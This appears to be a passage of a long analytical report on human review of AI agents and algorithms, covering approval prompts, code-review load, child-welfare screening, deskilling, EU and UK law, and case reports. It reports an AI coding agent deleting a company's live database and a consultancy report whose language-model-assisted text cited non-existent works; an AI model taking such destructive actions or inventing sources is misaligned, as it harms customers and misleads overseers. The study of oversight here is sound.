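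A change of method alone would have to be extreme to produce these numbers. Suppose users interrupt one fixed share of turns in sessions without approval and another fixed share in all other sessions, and the sessions are equally long. When sessions without approval rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9% only if the two shares are 21% and 1%:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

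0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

People are unlikely to interrupt 21 times as often in one kind of session as in another, so something else probably changed too. It may have been their judgment, the difficulty of their tasks or the mix of people in the data. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted often from the beginning.

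Most interruptions aren't corrections. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, the rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns includes only one or two additional corrections.

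The added interruptions have to make up for the rejections that disappear with the prompts. The agent takes about ten actions per turn, so 100 turns contain about 1,000 actions. If a fifth of them needed permission and the user rejected 3% of the prompts, she would stop six actions. If she switched off the prompts, she would lose those six rejections and gain perhaps four interruptions. She may still be better off if the rejections were mostly false alarms and the interruptions are well aimed, but the logs don't show whether they are.

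An approval prompt holds an action back, whereas an interruption stops only what comes next, and half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to interrupt. This is good enough for most work, because Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible, and a developer can repair the rest afterwards. Watching and interrupting may therefore work better than approval prompts for supervising ordinary coding, but worse for preventing rare disasters.

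Knowledge of the task seems to help more clearly than long experience with the tool. In the sessions analysed for Anthropic's June report, experts let the agent take about 12 actions per instruction and novices about five. Yet when sessions ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in a success that the transcript could confirm, compared with 4% of the novices'. The comparison is partly circular, because the model that rated expertise gave higher ratings to people who told the agent what to verify and corrected its mistakes. A session with an unnoticed error would also count as a success if the tests passed. With those reservations, the finding agrees with the experiment in which programming skill mattered more than experience with agents.

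### The shortcuts developers take

The logs record what people click, and the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain why. The 17 developers described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They check the agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They take passed tests as proof that the code is correct.
- They skim the output, the agent's reasons or its summary of changes for anything odd.
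- They trust the agent when they don't know the subject themselves.

Their main argument is about time. One developer said that criticising every step the agent takes is "not scalable if I have to move fast" and had put the effort into detailed specifications instead. Another pointed out that test results are easier to review than code. A third argued that nobody would need to look at the code again if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the customer wanted.

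That last argument is sound, but its condition is difficult to meet, especially when the agent also writes the tests. Suppose an agent misreads a pack of ten as a pack of twenty while writing a program that calculates the price per carton. It then writes a test that expects 47.5 cents per carton for a pack costing €9.50. The program passes because the test contains the same mistake. A person who checks only the result sees a pass, and even reading the test reveals the error only to someone who knows the pack size. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues left most such defects unrepaired despite a warning.

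Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is harder to defend, though the developers often saw no alternative. One had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought that "they looked legit". This kind of review could catch obvious mistakes but would probably miss subtle ones. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when their reports agreed. Agreement helps if the agents make different mistakes, but less if both tend to misread the same document in the same way.

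Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex to supervise completely. During the analysis, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and another saw them as ways of coping. The team settled on "imperfect-yet-necessary" after going back to the developers' motives. But a good motive doesn't make a shortcut effective, and the interviews contain no count of the errors that slipped through.

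The same people also adjusted their effort to the stakes. A developer who built prototypes for demonstrations was happy to let the agent "run wild". One who worked on part of a larger system approved every line, because colleagues' decisions relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. If a prototype fails, its developer usually finds out and deals with the consequences. In a larger system, a developer who saves time by checking less may leave a colleague with problems months later, so individual judgment is a less reliable guide to how much checking is enough.

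### Twice the output with the same revert rate

When developers stop approving an agent's individual actions, review shifts to the finished code, and there is more of it to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company met it in ten months. Over the same period, total pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

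| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer and month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without comment as before. A careful reviewer may approve code without comment after finding nothing to object to. But if reviewers had applied their old standard to twice as much code of similar quality, the number of reviews with comments should have doubled too.

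Despite this, two common indicators of quality barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that both measures miss many kinds of damage.

The merge rate is effectively an approval rate, so it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. It also changed more than it appears to, because the share of pull requests that were not merged rose by two thirds, from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have become stricter, or developers may have abandoned more of their agents' code because it took so little effort to produce.

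Reverts are more informative because they happen after approval, but the revert rate can stay the same while reviewers catch a smaller share of defects. Suppose that before the change, developers submit 100 pull requests a month, 10 of them defective. Reviewers catch 5, and developers later notice and revert 2 of the 5 that go live. After the change, developers submit 200 a month, 20 of them defective, and the busier reviewers again catch 5. If developers notice and revert 4 of the 15 that go live, the revert rate is still 2%, although the catch rate has fallen from 50% to 25% and three times as many defects have gone live. This requires developers to notice a smaller share of the live defects than before (27% instead of 40%), which is conceivable when fewer people have read the code.

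The flat revert rate has equally plausible harmless explanations. The agents may write better code than people did, or the AI reviewers may catch what people now miss. The flat rate does make it unlikely that a much larger share of changes now has defects that are serious, quick to show up and easy to undo. But it is weak evidence about undiscovered security holes, or about code that works but that no one will be able to maintain.

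He and colleagues checked whether AI-written code needed more repairs later, with mixed results. In the week after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but they were also more likely to add a feature, so they were busier overall. Over the whole period, though, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The data don't show how many of these fixes repaired new AI-written code and how many repaired old defects that developers finally had time for.

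He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. After the target was announced, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. This is evidence against the idea that people approve AI-written code without checking it carefully. Human review declined across the company because there was too much to read, whether people or AI had written it.

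This was a single company that placed no limits on spending for AI tools. A wider analysis, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI use and to 46% for the others. Some of that decline may reflect wordier code, which lowers the rate even if the number of comments stays the same.

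Findings from open-source projects are less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with an AI tool were closed without an explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from contributors with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones. Pull requests from four of the five agents also attracted more comments than human ones, which the paper interprets as a sign of more active reviewers. But comments are an uncertain measure of human attention, because automated reviewers wrote about half of them at the company He and colleagues studied.

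### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Some field evidence shows people catching a machine's errors. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the call screeners at its child-welfare hotline a tool that rates each case from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children. The screeners decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how the screeners responded to wrong scores, and Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) extended the analysis under the same main title.

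The fault occurred mainly because database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports could look like one with none. The researchers calculated what the score should have been and compared it with the one on the screen.

Screeners' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after its introduction, which shows that they used it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In particular, they avoided errors of omission, which here means dismissing a case because the tool scored it too low. They did slightly worse with the highest scores, where Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias. The tool marked these cases for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. This rule was meant to protect children from careless dismissals, but it also made wrong scores harder to override.

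Unlike many reviewers of agents, the screeners had the advantage of having heard the caller's account and being able to look up the family's records. A screener who knew about three earlier reports did not need to work out that the tool had failed. She only had to give her own evidence more weight than the tool's number. The buyer in the carton example would be in a similar position if she had read the supplier's quote before seeing the agent's spreadsheet.

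The study is a limited measure of how often reviewers catch errors. Many of the errors were mild, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from the same tool's corrected score, regardless of what later happened to the children. Some screeners who seemed to correct the tool may also have simply been ignoring it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If a fault gives a high-risk family a mid-range score, a screener who ignores such scores will handle the case well without suspecting a mistake. That still protects the child, but it would not help a reviewer who has only the machine's output.

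### Do people lose the skill they need for checking?

Independent judgment of this kind depends on skills that people may lose when a machine does part of the work. The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. They compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

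Before the tool was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After its introduction, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics doubt that the tool caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also thought three months was a short time for such experienced people to lose a skill. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex. Results from the later period give these doubts some support. Doctors using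 the tool in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also less than the 28.4% before the tool existed. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, something other than lost skill must have lowered the detection rate, because these doctors had the tool's help.

The study makes loss of skill plausible but does not establish it, because it had no comparison group. If detection had fallen at centres that introduced the tool but not at similar centres without it, workload and season would be less likely explanations. The study also measured how well doctors found polyps by themselves, which is slightly different from an orchestrator's task of recognising that somebody else's finding is wrong. A buyer who stops comparing quotes could lose both abilities, but nobody has shown that they fade at the same speed.

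### What knowledge workers report about their own thinking

Surveys of office workers most directly address the idea that people think less critically when they use AI. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples from 319 knowledge workers of how they used generative AI in their jobs. For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort that took compared with doing the task without AI.

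Participants usually reported less effort. Those with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task were less likely to report critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to. Participants also said their thinking shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

All of these findings are self-reported. The researchers had no record of the work and did not check whether any of the output was wrong. Less effort can mean carelessness, but it can also mean that the AI did the tedious part and left more time for the rest. People who trust the AI may check less because of that trust, or because they give it easy tasks that need little checking. Those who are confident in their own ability may really know the subject, or may just like to think of themselves as critical.

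The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is a reason to be careful with such answers. Ratings of critical thinking did not reliably distinguish people who had answered questions about a plan from those who had only clicked a button. A company that evaluates a course by asking employees whether they now think more critically would be relying on the same kind of rating.

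## Court rulings, legal duties and case reports

Some people review AI output because a law requires it. European and British rules specify which decisions need a human and what that person must be able to do, and courts have had to decide whether the review a company described was real. Most of these rules concern decisions about people, such as loans and dismissals. They could apply to an agent that shortlists job applicants, but would not apply to the carton order.

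### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 is addressed to providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes software for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

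- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum catch rate, and it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. In Skitka's flight simulation, explaining automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn about automation bias in the manual, but the deployer decides how long a reviewer has for each case.

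Deployers have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The sentence does not mention time, though a court could read "support" to include it. Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

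The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, including the buyer's purchasing agent. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, weakened this duty. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular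 level. According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. A company that sends its buyers on a suitable course has probably complied, even if the buyers catch no more errors afterwards.

The European Union also postponed Articles 14 and 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until December 2027, an employer who says the AI Act requires a course for reviewers can therefore cite only Article 4.

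### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

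A decision falls outside Article 22 if a human takes a real part in it, so companies have a reason to describe even a cursory check as review. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, therefore treats human review both as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and as a separate duty. The report says the review must be timely, meaningful and competent.

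Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not count as meaningful involvement.

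The new British rules took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A company can now automate most significant decisions if it informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

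This change gives companies less reason to pretend that somebody reviewed a decision, because they can often admit that nobody did. They still have some reason to pretend, because a company that claims meaningful human involvement does not have to provide these safeguards.

| Rule | What it requires | In force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers make high-risk systems possible to oversee, override and stop | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
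| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers assign competent, trained people with authority and support | From the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated significant decisions, with exceptions | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Since 5 February 2026 |

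### A credit score and a suspected fraud

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the role of the human. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the bank a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described the method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied information, while the bank made the decision.

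The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also pointed out that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have to.

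The judgment depended on how closely the outcome followed the score, which measures the score's influence but is a poor measure of a reviewer's carelessness. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with poor scores, and 20 of the scores are wrong. A loan officer who checks perfectly refuses 980 applicants, and one who reads nothing refuses all 1,000. With either officer, a poor score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The court's approach still suits its purpose, because applicants need an explanation of the score either way, but it can't identify the careless officer.

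The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in a judgment of 4 April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated the signs and that at least two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

The appeal court found that the human involvement, as far as Uber had shown it, was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. A driver can often explain something that looks like fraud in the data, such as an odd route, so a reviewer who sees only the software's output lacks part of the evidence.

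In the two cases, the courts considered how strongly the outcome depended on the machine's output, what the reviewers knew about the subject, whether they obtained evidence beyond that output, and whether the company could prove any of this. Uber's requirement that two employees agree was not enough to satisfy the court, which fits the finding that a second reviewer with the same evidence adds little.

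Neither court measured how many errors the humans caught. Some of the drivers may have committed fraud and deserved to lose their accounts, even if the review was symbolic. A company in Uber's position could have strengthened its case with a seeded-error test. If its team had cleared most of a set of drivers whom the software had wrongly flagged, it would have been difficult to call the review symbolic.

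### What the British regulator expects

The most detailed recent guidance on real human review is a draft from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO opened a consultation on the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. It had indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, but in late November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming.

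Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that, under the draft, reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before there is a decision to influence. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a law firm's summary, adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome.

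These criteria exclude much of what an orchestrator does. Someone who carefully limits an agent's permissions and then lets it reject job applicants is not meaningfully involved in any of the rejections, nor is someone who reads a sample of them a week later. Yet restricting permissions in advance may prevent more harm than approving each action. The legal test concerns whether a person took part in a particular decision about an individual, so a company's compliance does not establish whether its system is safe.

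The ICO's older advice says more about the reviewer's attitude. In a 2019 summary of its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, the ICO said reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation rather than routinely apply it. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) adds that reviewers should learn "a healthy level of scepticism", have a sense of how often the system could be wrong, and be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it.

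Companies can easily overlook the last point when they plan a course. A reviewer whose manager complains about every delayed order has a reason to approve doubtful ones, even if she has learned to question them well. Knowing how often the system fails would also help her decide how strict to be, but only if the company has measured it.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Participants at a meeting about recruitment, described in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, said it was a key challenge both to ensure that the human's part was not tokenistic and to demonstrate this. An employer can record who clicked "reject" and when, but neither this record nor the approval rate shows whether anyone read the application.

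Rules specific to AI agents are still to come. In October 2026 the ICO asked organisations how they manage the data protection risks of agents, and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that an agent's level of autonomy should be a deliberate choice, with approval thresholds that match the risk. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. This would settle in advance who is responsible for an agent whose work crosses several departments.

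The ICO's November report on online advertising applies the same thinking to agents that run campaigns. According to Hunton's summary, *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, meaningful oversight takes more than looking at the results afterwards. The organisation should know the agent's objectives, what personal data it can use, what actions it can take and when a person can intervene. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the ICO plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027 either.

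### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can make things worse. He examined 41 of them. Some restrict decisions made without a human, some stress the official's freedom to overrule the algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. He then reviewed research on people who work with algorithms and concluded that they mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them.

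His more original claim is that the rule creates a false sense of security. If officials and the public believe that a human will catch the errors, a government agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm that it could not otherwise defend. He also argues that when something goes wrong, the blame can shift from the people who bought or built the system to the employee who approved its output.

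A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose caseworkers deciding 1,000 benefit claims on their own would get 60 wrong, while an algorithm would get 100 wrong. Caseworkers who review the algorithm's decisions correct 15 of its errors and add none. That leaves 85 errors, 25 more than if the caseworkers had decided the claims themselves. If the agency would not have bought the algorithm without the promise of human review, that promise led to the increase, even though the review itself corrected some errors.

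*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, illustrates the reasoning that worries Green. The court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The judge's discretion helped justify using a score whose calculation the company behind it kept secret. The court did not test whether judges actually corrected for the score's weaknesses.

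People who work on oversight share part of this concern. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea", the researcher Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. Aquino reports that Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, told IBM's magazine that "the only accountable entity is the human being". That is right as a principle, but it doesn't specify which human is accountable, and a clerk assigned 400 cases a day is easier to blame than the executive who set that number.

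One reply to Green is that newer laws do not rely on the reviewer alone. The AI Act also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 presents oversight as a measure against the risks that remain after those requirements are met. A faulty high-risk system would still break the law even if a human oversaw it. This is a good answer for high-risk systems once the rules apply, but a weak one for the many uses of AI outside that category.

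In the Uber judgment, symbolic review did not legitimise the company's system, because the law gave that review no effect. But the drivers first had to lose their accounts, lose in court and then appeal. Most people who receive an automated refusal will not do that, so symbolic review can protect a company for years.

Green's reading of the evidence can also be disputed. The call screeners in Allegheny County, who had information of their own, were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions with that in mind, much as democracies do with officials. His principles include justifying decisions, limiting overseers' terms and making their decisions open to challenge. On this view, poor results are a reason to change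 the conditions of review before abandoning it.

A human may also be valuable for reasons other than catching errors. A person who has lost a benefit may want somebody to listen and to answer for the decision. This is a strong argument for letting people appeal to a human, but a weaker one for requiring a human to sign every decision beforehand, since the affected person never sees that signature.

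Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify the use, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. He doesn't propose removing humans. His criticism is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present, and much weaker against rules that require proof that the oversight works. None of the laws described here requires a company to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, so the criticism still applies. A private company doesn't put its purchasing agent to a public vote, but its management could require the same evidence before relying on the buyer to catch mistakes.

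### What reviewers saw, and how long they had

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, describes software that Cigna, an American health insurer, used to flag claims for denial. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of procedures the company accepted for it and sent mismatches in batches to Cigna's doctors, who signed the denials. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

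That is 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the journalists that approving 50 denials took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not open patients' files. The doctors had the authority to stop a denial and presumably the medical knowledge to recognise a wrong one, but they could use neither without reading the case, and a course in critical thinking would not have changed that.

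Cigna disputed the account, saying that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that no one was refused care because the patients had already received their treatment. The figures establish that the doctors' signatures were no evidence that a doctor had considered the patient, but they don't show how many denials were wrong, because many of the mismatches may have been genuine.

In 2025, the Australian government published a review by Deloitte's Australian firm of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book he immediately realised he had never heard of. Deloitte issued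 a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

Before publication, reviewers at Deloitte and the department could have read the finished text, in which the references looked normal, and could have held it back. Neither organisation has given a full account of who checked the references or how long they had. Rudge noticed the false book because he knew the field, but someone without his knowledge could have found the error by looking up each title in a library catalogue. For this kind of mistake, a routine check works as well as expertise, provided somebody carries it out.

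When the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the live database in April 2026, the founder, Crane, had no approval step and only nine seconds to intervene. He noticed the failure when customers texted him that their systems were down. Car rental firms lost reservations and new customers' registrations. Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

An approval prompt might not have been enough to prevent this. Aquino reports that the storage volume had the same name in the test and live environments. If a prompt had asked Crane to confirm the deletion of a volume by that name, he could reasonably have assumed it meant the test copy, because the agent was supposed to be working in the test environment. A useful prompt would have had to state that the volume held live customer data. A token without permission to delete anything would have prevented the deletion even if Crane had been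 away.

Successful review is easier to find in open-source software, where volunteers discuss proposed changes and reported faults, often in public. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he describes a stream of security reports written with AI, many of them about faults that don't exist. Only about 5% of the reports submitted in the first half of 2025 described real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the team's seven members usually looked at each report, for between half an hour and three hours.

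The curl team had almost everything the Cigna doctors lacked. They knew the code, could test each claim against it and could reject a report before it had any effect. Errors were also very common, which makes people more alert, and the reports came from strangers who hoped for a reward. An orchestrator who has worked with a reliable agent for months has less reason for suspicion. At two reports a week, checking would have taken between 3 and 24 hours of the team's time, and the project stopped paying rewards for such reports in early 2026.

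In another successful case, from July 2026, an open-source maintainer rejected malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

| Case | What the reviewer saw | Time available or spent | What the reviewer could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | A batch of flagged claims, without the patients' files | 1.2 seconds per claim | The denial |
| Deloitte | A finished report with plausible references | Not public | Publication |
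| PocketOS | The agent at work, with no request for approval | Nine seconds | In practice, nothing |
| curl | The full report and the program's code | Half an hour to three hours | Acceptance of the report |

The successful reviewers in the table had the evidence and the time to use it. But four cases that differ in almost every respect can't show whether the evidence or the time mattered more, or how often reviewers with the same advantages fail.

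### Why the public hears mostly about failures

Public cases make human review look worse than it is, because its successes are rarely reported. Some of the people harmed by a deleted database talk to journalists, but nobody outside the company hears about it when a buyer sends back a faulty order and the agent corrects it.

Public cases can greatly understate how often reviewers catch errors. Suppose agents make 1,000 serious errors and reviewers catch 900 of them. If one in ten missed errors becomes public, but only one in a thousand caught errors does, the public learns of an average of 10 failures and 0.9 successes. An estimate based on these cases would put the catch rate at about 8%, when it is actually 90%.

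Many missed errors never come to light, which creates a bias in the other direction. If nobody had recognised the invented book, the report for the Australian government might still count as sound work. A company with no known incidents may have excellent reviewers or errors that no one has noticed. No one can work out from the public record how far the two biases cancel out.

The details that become public often come from parties with a stake in the story. Crane had reason to emphasise his suppliers' faults, and Cigna to play down its software's role. Successful catches are most likely to be published when they were part of a test or had become a nuisance, as at curl, so even the published ones are unusual.

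Aviation partly fills this gap with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Since 1976, pilots and controllers in the United States have been able to use it to report mistakes and near misses, including those that somebody corrected in time. Reports under the AI Act will not fill the gap for agents, because the Act requires reports of serious incidents, and an error that a reviewer catches usually doesn't cause one. A company could keep its own record of caught errors, noting what the reviewer saw and what made her suspicious. The record would not include the errors she missed, but it could help the company decide which evidence to put on the approval screen.
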